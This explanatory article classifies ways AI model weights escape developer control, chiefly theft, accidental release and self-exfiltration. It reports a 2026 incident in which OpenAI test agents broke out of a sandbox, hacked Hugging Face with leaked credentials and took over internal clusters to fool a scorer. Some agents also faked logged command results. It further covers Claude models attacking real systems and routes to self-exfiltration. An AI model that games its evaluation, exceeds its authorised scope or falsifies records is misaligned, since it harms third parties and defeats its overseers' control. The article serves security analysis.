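# How to tell apart theft, accidental release and self-exfiltration of AI models

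## Three ways a model can leave its developer's control

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists largely of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use those models only over the internet. A developer can lose control of the weights in three ways. In theft, a person or organisation takes them without permission. In accidental release, the developer, or someone it trusted with a copy, lets them out by mistake. In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights to outside computers. Press reports and policy papers often use the same words for all three, although the causes differ and a measure that prevents one may do little to prevent the others.

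### Weights, copies and running costs

A model of this kind is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

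Training a model produces a set of files, and a copy of those files works exactly as well as the original. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of the largest models in the terabytes and treats that size as a help to defenders, since such a large transfer is easier to notice. Copying a model still takes far less effort than training one. Two terabytes fit on an ordinary consumer hard disk, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about four and a half hours.

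To run the model, whoever holds the weights also needs its architecture and enough computing power. The architecture is the layout of the network before training. Many of the developer's staff know it, and a skilled person might work it out from the weights. The computing power is for inference, which means producing answers from a trained model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are from 2024, and the holder must still own or rent a group of high-end chips with enough memory to load the model. Many organisations could afford that, though very few could afford the training.

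Developers usually have more than one copy of a model to guard. The training cluster holds the current weights and usually some earlier versions, and the servers that run the model for customers hold more copies. Some developers train on hardware owned by specialised computing companies, so copies are also kept in buildings the developer doesn't run. In a talk on data centre security, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, and that she expected developers to reduce this.

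A customer can also hold a copy of a model's weights. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs American nuclear weapons, announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 on its own supercomputer. The weights had arrived that May in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

Every extra copy of a model is another that the developer could lose control of, and strong protection for the main store does not protect a forgotten duplicate elsewhere. RAND therefore advises developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems with restricted access. This is feasible because most work with a model does not require reading the full weights. Users and researchers can send questions through an interface and get answers back. Know-how about training is much harder to contain. *Securing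 AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Who acts, and with what intention

In a theft, a person or organisation deliberately takes the model's weights without permission. The thief may be an outsider, or an insider who misuses legitimate access, sometimes because others have tricked or pressured them. In an accidental release, a mistake makes the weights available to people who should not have them. In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights, without authorisation, to computers its developer does not control.

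A hypothetical company has an unpublished model called Heron. It would be theft if an engineer there took money from a competitor and, over six weeks, copied Heron's weights in small pieces to the competitor's storage account.

Heron could also leave through an accidental release. Suppose the engineer is honest, but a colleague trying to publish a small demonstration model picks the wrong folder and uploads Heron to a public download site. The colleague notices the next morning, after 300 downloads.

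In the last version, Heron is working as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to repair the company's servers. It comes across a password for the weight store, uses an old company account to rent a machine elsewhere, sends its weights there and starts a second copy. This is self-exfiltration because Heron moved its own weights without anyone asking for it or approving it.

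The engineer meant to take Heron and the colleague meant to publish something else, but people disagree about whether a model can mean to do anything. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, argues that large models show something like a built-in personality. He is answering the objection that models are only tools and want nothing, so it makes no sense to talk of their escaping. We can apply the definition of self-exfiltration without settling this, because it depends on what the model did and whether anyone with authority had approved it.

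Some cases meet two definitions at once. *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (Leike, 2023), written while Leike worked at OpenAI, lists three ways a model could get out: persuading an employee to take the weights out, deceiving an employee into doing so, and exploiting flaws in the software around it. In the first two, the employee moves the files. Leike also counts as self-exfiltration cases where a person inside or outside the company instructs the model to copy itself out. The developer then has to both find the thief and explain the model's behaviour.

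### What follows each kind of loss

| | Theft | Accidental release | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the copy | The thief, or whoever is behind the thief | Whoever found it, often an unknown number of people | At first perhaps no person, only a running copy on a rented or hijacked machine |
| Computing power | Ample if a state or a large company is behind it | Anything from a laptop to a data centre | The copy has to rent or steal it |
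| Does the developer know? | Possibly never | Usually soon, if the files are public | Only if monitoring catches the transfer or the copy attracts attention |
| Chance of recall | Slim, even if investigators find the thief | Good only before the first download | Depends on the machine's owner, and on there being no further copies |
| Safeguards | Thief can remove them | Any capable downloader can remove them | The model's own training remains, the developer's monitoring does not |

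Safeguards hold up poorly in all three cases. A developer protects a model partly with filters that check questions and answers and staff who watch for abuse, and partly by training it to refuse certain requests. The filters and monitoring don't come with the model when it leaves the developer's servers. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but a holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, and cites thousands of published text models that people have altered for this purpose. This evidence comes from models that developers gave away, but it also applies to stolen ones because the holder has the same kind of files and the same freedom to change them.

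A self-exfiltrated copy may still have its refusals intact at first, since nobody has tampered with it yet, but its escape shows that its training failed in one important respect. Leike adds that such a copy might guard itself poorly, so criminals could steal it.

He also thinks that exfiltration is "likely impossible to reverse", because copies are easy to make and hard to track down. Developers have partial remedies, which depend on how the model got out. After an accidental release, they can ask the download site to remove the files. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual misusers, although a determined person can usually find a copy elsewhere. After a self-exfiltration, the developer has to reach the owners of the machines running the model, who may be slow or unwilling to help. If a thief runs the model in their own data centre, the developer has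 no third party to ask.

How much harm a self-exfiltrated model can do depends mostly on the computing power it can get. A state that steals Heron can put it to work the same day. A copy on its own has to pay its cloud bills, and Leike expected it to settle into some niche that covered them, quite possibly crime. He doubted that it could keep up with the developers' newer models, because that would take a great many chips and world-class skill in machine learning. His point about skill has weakened since 2023. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said in an open letter that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. His point about chips still holds, at least for a copy that has to find its hardware unnoticed.

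### Leak, escape and exfiltration

Readers cannot tell what happened from a headline that uses one of these three words, such as "leak". In 2024, RAND considered at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, to have been "irreversibly leaked", and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true only if a leak need not be a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use "leak" both for what spies extract and for what employees give away in casual conversation.

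"Escape" is confusing in a different way, because people often use it when no weights are known to have moved. In the summer of 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described how OpenAI models under test had broken out of a sandbox (an isolated environment), reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In *But have the weights left the server*, a blogger demanded that OpenAI show that no copy was running on somebody else's computer. Commenters replied that nothing OpenAI had disclosed suggested a breach of the weights, and that the computer where an agent runs its commands is almost certainly separate from the better guarded one that holds the model. That inference is reasonable, but the commenters were outsiders, and one of them called it a guess. Another commenter pointed out that the program steering a model could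 move outside without the weights and use stolen credentials to keep calling the model on the company's servers. The developer would then have lost control of what the model was doing, even though no weights had left.

Security specialists use "exfiltration" for any unauthorised transfer of data out of a system, whoever carries it out. RAND writes about attackers exfiltrating weights, while Leike writes about models doing so. Leike also describes open source models as "already exfiltrated with their release", which extends the term beyond unauthorised transfers to a developer's own decision to publish.

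American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI capabilities often concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation copies abilities, but the original weights stay on the developer's machines.

### Deliberate open-weight release

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has deliberately published for download. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Most developers of these models keep the training code and data private, though people often call the models open source. Customers who use a model only through an app or a programming interface never receive its weights.

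The consequences of publication closely resemble those of an accidental release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and ready to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with its published model gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month.

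Deliberate publication differs from losing a model in what the developer can do beforehand. A company that plans to publish can keep dangerous material out of the training data, let outside auditors examine the model, release it to small groups first, or decide against release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Developers also test models they mean to keep private, sometimes with the safeguards removed, but for those models they rely partly on filters and monitoring that a lost copy would not have. Private models are also more capable on average. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of them are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models. If that holds, someone who steals a private model or downloads one released by accident gets a model some months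 ahead of what anyone can have for free. RAND notes that once a model has been published, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

Authorisation is therefore a better test than location. Leike's rule of thumb is that you control a model if it is running on your servers. By that rule, OpenAI lost control of o3 when the briefcases reached Los Alamos, yet it had agreed to the transfer and knew who held the copy. Goedecke describes the reverse case, in which a model arranges for its own weights to go out as an ordinary open-weight release. The release would look normal to anyone downloading the files, but the developer never decided to publish them, so the case belongs under self-exfiltration.

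## Sorting an incident or a claim into the right threat

A reader can work out which threat a report describes by setting aside labels such as "leak" and "escape" and asking five questions in order:

1. What left: the weights, code, documents, the model's answers, or only its actions?
2. Who or what moved it?
3. Did anyone intend that, and if so, who?
4. Can whoever received it run the model?
5. What does the source know, and what does it infer?

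### What each question settles

The first question is what left, because theft, accidental release and self-exfiltration all concern model weights. If no weights left, the case is none of the three, however serious it is.

| What left | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Theft, accidental release or self-exfiltration, depending on the next two answers |
| Code or documents | A loss of secrets, which may help a rival build a model but gives nobody a model to run |
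| Answers | Ordinary use, unauthorised access to a hosted model, or distillation |
| Only actions | A sandbox breakout, if the model acted outside the isolated environment that should have confined it |

Security logs may not be enough to establish who moved the weights, because they usually identify an account but don't always show who was using it. A transfer from an engineer's account could have been made by the engineer, a thief with the engineer's password, or an AI agent the engineer had left running.

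The engineer who sold Heron and the colleague who uploaded it by mistake differ in intention. We judge a person's intention by whether they meant to take those files and knew they had no permission. For a model, investigators can establish from records what task it had, what its instructions allowed, and whether it got around a control.

Whether the recipient can run the model affects how urgent the incident is more than which threat it is. Someone who has an encrypted copy without the key, or only a third of the files, does not yet have a working model. Running the model is also a good test of claims, since someone who says they have a private model's weights can prove it that way.

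The last question applies to every answer before it. A company describing its own logs is in a different position from an outside expert who is guessing, or a reporter paraphrasing either of them. Early accounts also change, and a source may leave something out only because nobody looked for it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products.

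OpenAI described what happened in a technical report on August 26. Since May, agents in training and testing had been leaving each other notes on the server that supplied their software packages, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. On June 27, on-call staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy use brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and the next day agents were on the internet again.

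The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. Between July 10 and July 13 they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, used them, and then widened their access. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also collected credentials for its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

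Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on July 19, connected the two events the next day, and disclosed its part on July 21. By then the agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

Two outside organisations, the AI model evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were running an internal research model, and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month.

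### The five answers

Code, credentials and data left Hugging Face. According to the published record, only actions and some credentials left OpenAI, including a signing key that agents copied to an outside site. OpenAI's timeline uses "exfiltration" and "exfiltrated" several times, always about Hugging Face's material. Hugging Face had written of "self-migrating command-and-control", in a passage that CyberScoop quoted. Command-and-control is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to machines it has broken into, though the phrase could sound like a model moving itself from place to place.

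The agents did the moving, and neither OpenAI nor the outside reviewers found a person directing them. Nobody at OpenAI intended it. The agents had instructions to use one specific flaw in one target program, and many noted in their written reasoning that they were going beyond this, including one that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.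 The tools labelled 97 of them as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The researchers did not have time to check the labels closely, but copying a model's weights is not among the seven motives in their table.

Nobody in the published record received a model they could run. The agents did leave small programs on other machines, and some programs of this kind kept sending messages after the agent that wrote them had stopped. Such a program is a few pages of code and cannot think or plan as the model can. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. This fits a model that was still running at OpenAI and sending commands from there, but the evidence is weak because an outside copy might have kept quiet.

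Based on these answers, the incident was a sandbox breakout. The agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network also counts as unauthorised internal operation, where a model runs on its developer's own computers in ways the developer has not approved and does not oversee.

Several early accounts needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. OpenAI also mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like its next product. On July 28 it explained that this was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that none of the models involved were intended for the public, although one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was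 already on sale.

Others were clearer about what was uncertain. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the model had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Later evidence supports him. The Record listed what OpenAI had not yet disclosed, including which data the agents had accessed and for how long.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the weights

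In the technical report, OpenAI mentions the weights only when describing its response. By July 23 it had locked down the weights of the research model's family. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and began replacing the encryption keys.

OpenAI doesn't describe any copying of weights to outside computers, but it doesn't say that none took place. It writes that the agents' activity had no impact on customer data or on how its products worked, but gives no such assurance about weights. The lockdown is weak evidence either way, because a company would sensibly take those steps after any intruder had read hundreds of its secrets. OpenAI names a few of the secrets but doesn't specify whether any of them gave access to stored weights.

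The outside review can't fill this gap, because its agreed scope left out the extent of the security compromise and ended at July 13. The agents gained their deepest known access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19, so the reviewers did not examine the period that matters most for the weights.

The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had faked the recorded result of a command in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but as written they are hard to reconcile. Network records would be better evidence than agents' transcripts for a claim that no weights had left.

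It is still more likely than not that the weights did not leave OpenAI. The agents were trying to get a test score, and a copy of the model would not obviously have helped. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, and that file came from someone else's account. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how much data left its research network between July 8 and July 20, and whether any account the agents controlled could read stored weights.

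### "Escape" in the headlines

Press coverage often gave the impression that the models themselves had moved elsewhere. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) had the most vivid headline. It is defensible if "cages" means sandboxes, but readers will naturally think the models had left their developers' computers. The Center for AI Safety told its readers that OpenAI's models had been "loose on the internet for several days". According to the published record, only requests and commands from agents in OpenAI's test environment had reached the internet.

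Its newsletter also said that the models had hacked other companies. OpenAI gave a narrower account in its July 28 update, saying that the models had used four accounts on four other services and that it had seen no evidence of wider damage to those services. The models did break into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact.

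*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI, but the company's July 21 statement does not contain it. "Rogue" suggests that a model has abandoned its task, whereas these agents were pursuing theirs far too hard.

"Escape" is clearer when the writer specifies what the model escaped from. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned a separate OpenAI model that had "escaped a sandbox" and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described the models as "breaking out of their testing environments". Both phrases identify the boundary that failed without implying that any weights had moved.

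### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta has also reported that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

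In Anthropic's cases, the models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models didn't have to break through a barrier, so "escape" describes these incidents even less well than it describes OpenAI's. The models did then attack real systems. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

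In these cases, model actions reached outside the sandbox, and in one incident Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Sandbox breakout is the closest label, although human error contributed. The cases aren't accidental releases, because the error opened a network connection but didn't put any weights within reach of outsiders.

### Cases that need two labels

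A case needs two labels when two parties each did something that meets a definition, or when one act meets two definitions.

Suppose a criminal group sends an AI agent into the network of Heron's developer and the agent brings back Heron's weights. This is theft, and the agent is the thief's tool. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents in this way and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat. If the criminals instead trick Heron itself into sending out its own weights, the incident is both theft by the group and self-exfiltration by Heron.

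An agent might also copy out a different model's weights without being asked. No definition quite covers this, because no person took the weights and the agent did not copy its own model's weights. If both models belong to the same developer, self-exfiltration is the closest fit, since the developer has to explain what its own model did. One model's work can carry over to another, as it did on July 19, when agents running a different OpenAI research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

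If Heron persuades an employee to copy its files out, the label depends on what the employee understood. If the employee knew that the company forbids it, the case is both insider theft and self-exfiltration. If the employee believed Heron's story that this was a routine backup, the case is only self-exfiltration, because the employee didn't deliberately take anything.

During the July attack, one agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It proposed this to the other agents, and one of them vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. According to Wijk and colleagues, the first agent appeared to accept the veto. This is some evidence that the agents observed a limit on manipulating people, although they were breaking into a company at the time.

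Suppose an employee mistakenly makes public a cloud storage folder that contains Heron's weights. That is an accidental release from the moment the folder becomes public, even before anyone downloads the files. If an intruder then finds the folder, realises what it holds and takes a copy, there is also a theft. Someone who downloads the files without knowing what they are has not committed a theft. Investigators should date the release and any theft separately, because the time between them shows how long the developer had to notice the exposure.

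If the employee instead exposes only a password, the weights are still behind a login, and an intruder has to use someone else's identity to reach them. That is theft, with the exposed password as a contributing cause. The Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents found had made this kind of mistake. On July 10, one agent found 14 working credentials in a single public dataset.

The hardest case to sort is a model that publishes weights by mistake while doing its job. Suppose the company asks Heron to publish a small demonstration model, gives it permission to upload files, and Heron picks the folder with its own weights in it. The literal definition of self-exfiltration covers this, because Heron copied its own weights out and nobody had approved that transfer. Accidental release is still the better label, because Heron was using its permission for the intended purpose and made an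 error that a human colleague could also make. A required check before any upload would catch the error whether Heron or a person made it.

If an approval step blocks the upload and Heron gets around it to finish the job, the case needs both labels, because Heron did not mean to release its own weights but did defeat a control meant to prevent their release. Similarly, to finish their tasks, some of the July agents copied other people's private material from Hugging Face into public datasets, where outsiders could have found it.

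## Judging the risk of theft

Judging the risk of theft means estimating what different attackers can do, then checking the estimate against known thefts. RAND researchers (2024) made the fullest public estimate. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed 38 ways to attack a developer and scored how feasible each attack was for each class. They used the scores to work out five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5.

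### Five classes of attacker

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one spy agency can appear in several rows of the table, depending on how much it wants the target. OC stands for operational capacity.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
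| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with infrastructure a state has built over decades | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

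An employee with access to sensitive systems belongs in OC3 even without money or much hacking skill. RAND puts insiders and criminal groups in the same category because defending against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. SL2 therefore isn't designed to stop a company's own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

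RAND defines each of the first four security levels as likely to stop all or most attackers in the corresponding class. For SL5, the top level, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

Fifteen of the 38 routes are ordinary hacking, in four categories: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, using someone else's credentials, defeating the login system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy with weaker protection.

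The other 23 routes fall into five categories. Some are specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine learning software. Others involve intercepting data, by eavesdropping or by picking up signals that equipment gives off. Physical access ranges from planting a device to a military takeover of the building. Attackers can also go through a supplier, or use human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting employees.

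Strong protection in one category does not help with the others. A company that has encrypted all its files can still hire a spy.

RAND included a route if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported attacks that have never become public. The study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as copying, so its AI-specific category includes distillation. The total of 38 routes therefore slightly overstates the number of ways to steal the weights themselves.

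### How RAND scored the routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and most of the others worked in government or the security industry. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where they could discuss their disagreements. The final scores are a rough consensus rather than an average, because some experts answered in words or ranges and most commented on fewer than half of the routes. When an expert called an attack infeasible but known cases showed otherwise, RAND relied on the cases.

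The experts gave these scores for an imagined average technology company with only basic security, so a score of 5 doesn't mean that the attack would work on Google. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The scores are therefore not the chance that someone will steal a particular company's weights.

Each score covers a single operation, but the risk of theft grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though AI companies are only some of their targets.

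The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, and they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They disagreed much more about the strongest attackers (OC4 and OC5), and about spying, physical access and suppliers. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, which could also do the most with stolen weights.

RAND warns that its scores may be too low, partly because capable attackers probably have methods that no outside expert knows about. It also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. Weights would be much harder to protect from the developer's own government if that government were willing to use its powers at home.

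The scores are also two years old. RAND defines its classes of attacker by their people and money, but AI agents can now do part of the work those people would do. Nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and an attacker with a similar model could probably carry out some attacks that RAND's experts thought needed a larger team.

RAND used the scores to assign security measures to levels. It put measures against each attack route in the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for that route. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs defences against them only if it is aiming for SL4 or SL5. RAND intended the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a compliance standard.

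### What thieves have taken so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading private model's weights. The International AI Safety Report found no such case up to December 2025, and the cases reported since then involve documents, access or answers rather than weights.

The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND cites come closest to theft. Both companies had given copies of the weights to selected outsiders, and the weights then spread without permission. If a recipient deliberately passed them on, that was theft, even though it required no break-in.

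People have stolen other things from AI companies. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He took thousands of pages of confidential material, including information about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

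In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria saw no indication that "any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government" (quoted in *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, MLex, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding, who is appealing, received a prison sentence of one year less a day and has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, Miller, 2026).

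The US government has continued to treat the case as a foreign threat. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Accounts from before August, such as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, still describe the theft as espionage for China, so it is worth checking the date of any source that cites the case as proof of state involvement.

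The case shows what an insider can do, although Ding took documents rather than model weights. He was indicted in March 2024, nearly two years after the first thefts.

Some other cases are still only allegations. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, claimed in a lawsuit that a former researcher had admitted in writing to stealing secrets to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging thefts by the staff it hired. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed that suit for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She held that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling concerned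 OpenAI's conduct, so it did not settle what the researcher took.

Outsiders have broken in too. In early 2023, hackers got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. They apparently did not reach training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the break-in from The New York Times the following year.

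### Why silence is weak evidence

A company can know about an intrusion for a year without the public hearing of it. If weights are stolen, the company may not know either, because copying them leaves the originals in place. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state with stolen weights would also have good reason to run them in secret.

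Some evidence points the other way. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of using false accounts to query American models on a huge scale so as to imitate them. A company with stolen weights could query its own copy as often as it liked, so these campaigns suggest that the six companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying. They are much weaker evidence about whether Chinese intelligence agencies have the weights, since those agencies might not share what they steal.

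### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

News reports often describe three other kinds of loss as model theft. One is unauthorised use, in which people get access to a model that is still running on computers its developer or a contractor controls.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's ability to attack computer systems. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum got access to the model that same day and used it regularly afterwards, though not for cyberattacks. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

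Fortune (2026) described how the group got in. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier taken that information from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment.

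Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group had the model's weights, although Fortune wrote that the model had "leaked". Anthropic could cut off the group's access, which no developer can do with a stolen copy. The case is still relevant to theft because the group got in through a supplier, one of RAND's nine categories, and apparently kept its access for two weeks. A more ambitious group might have tried to reach the weights from the contractor's systems.

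### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The campaigns went back to at least late 2024, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

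Anthropic had reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why a developer can't find such campaigns just by looking for unusually busy customers.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but they object to the false accounts, the proxy services that hid where requests came from, and the attempts to get around the developers' controls.

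The agencies also claimed, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The published totals are not enough to establish this. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens would be a small part, although a model can learn far more from a strong model's worked answers than from the same amount of ordinary web text.

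Press coverage has blurred the line between distillation and theft. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) covered a White House memo on distillation in April and described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks. The agencies later said the companies mostly sent questions through services open to paying customers.

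A distiller also ends up with less than a thief does. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in the memo that distilled models sell for less than the American ones but do not match their full capabilities. He added that distillation lets the makers of these models strip out safety protections. Stealing weights has a similar effect.

### Theft of research methods

The third kind of loss is the theft of research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's approach to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or efficient. Drawing on 20 experts, they listed 44 routes to stealing them, including six new ones that apply mainly to knowledge. For instance, a spy can get a researcher talking at a party or read a screen over someone's shoulder.

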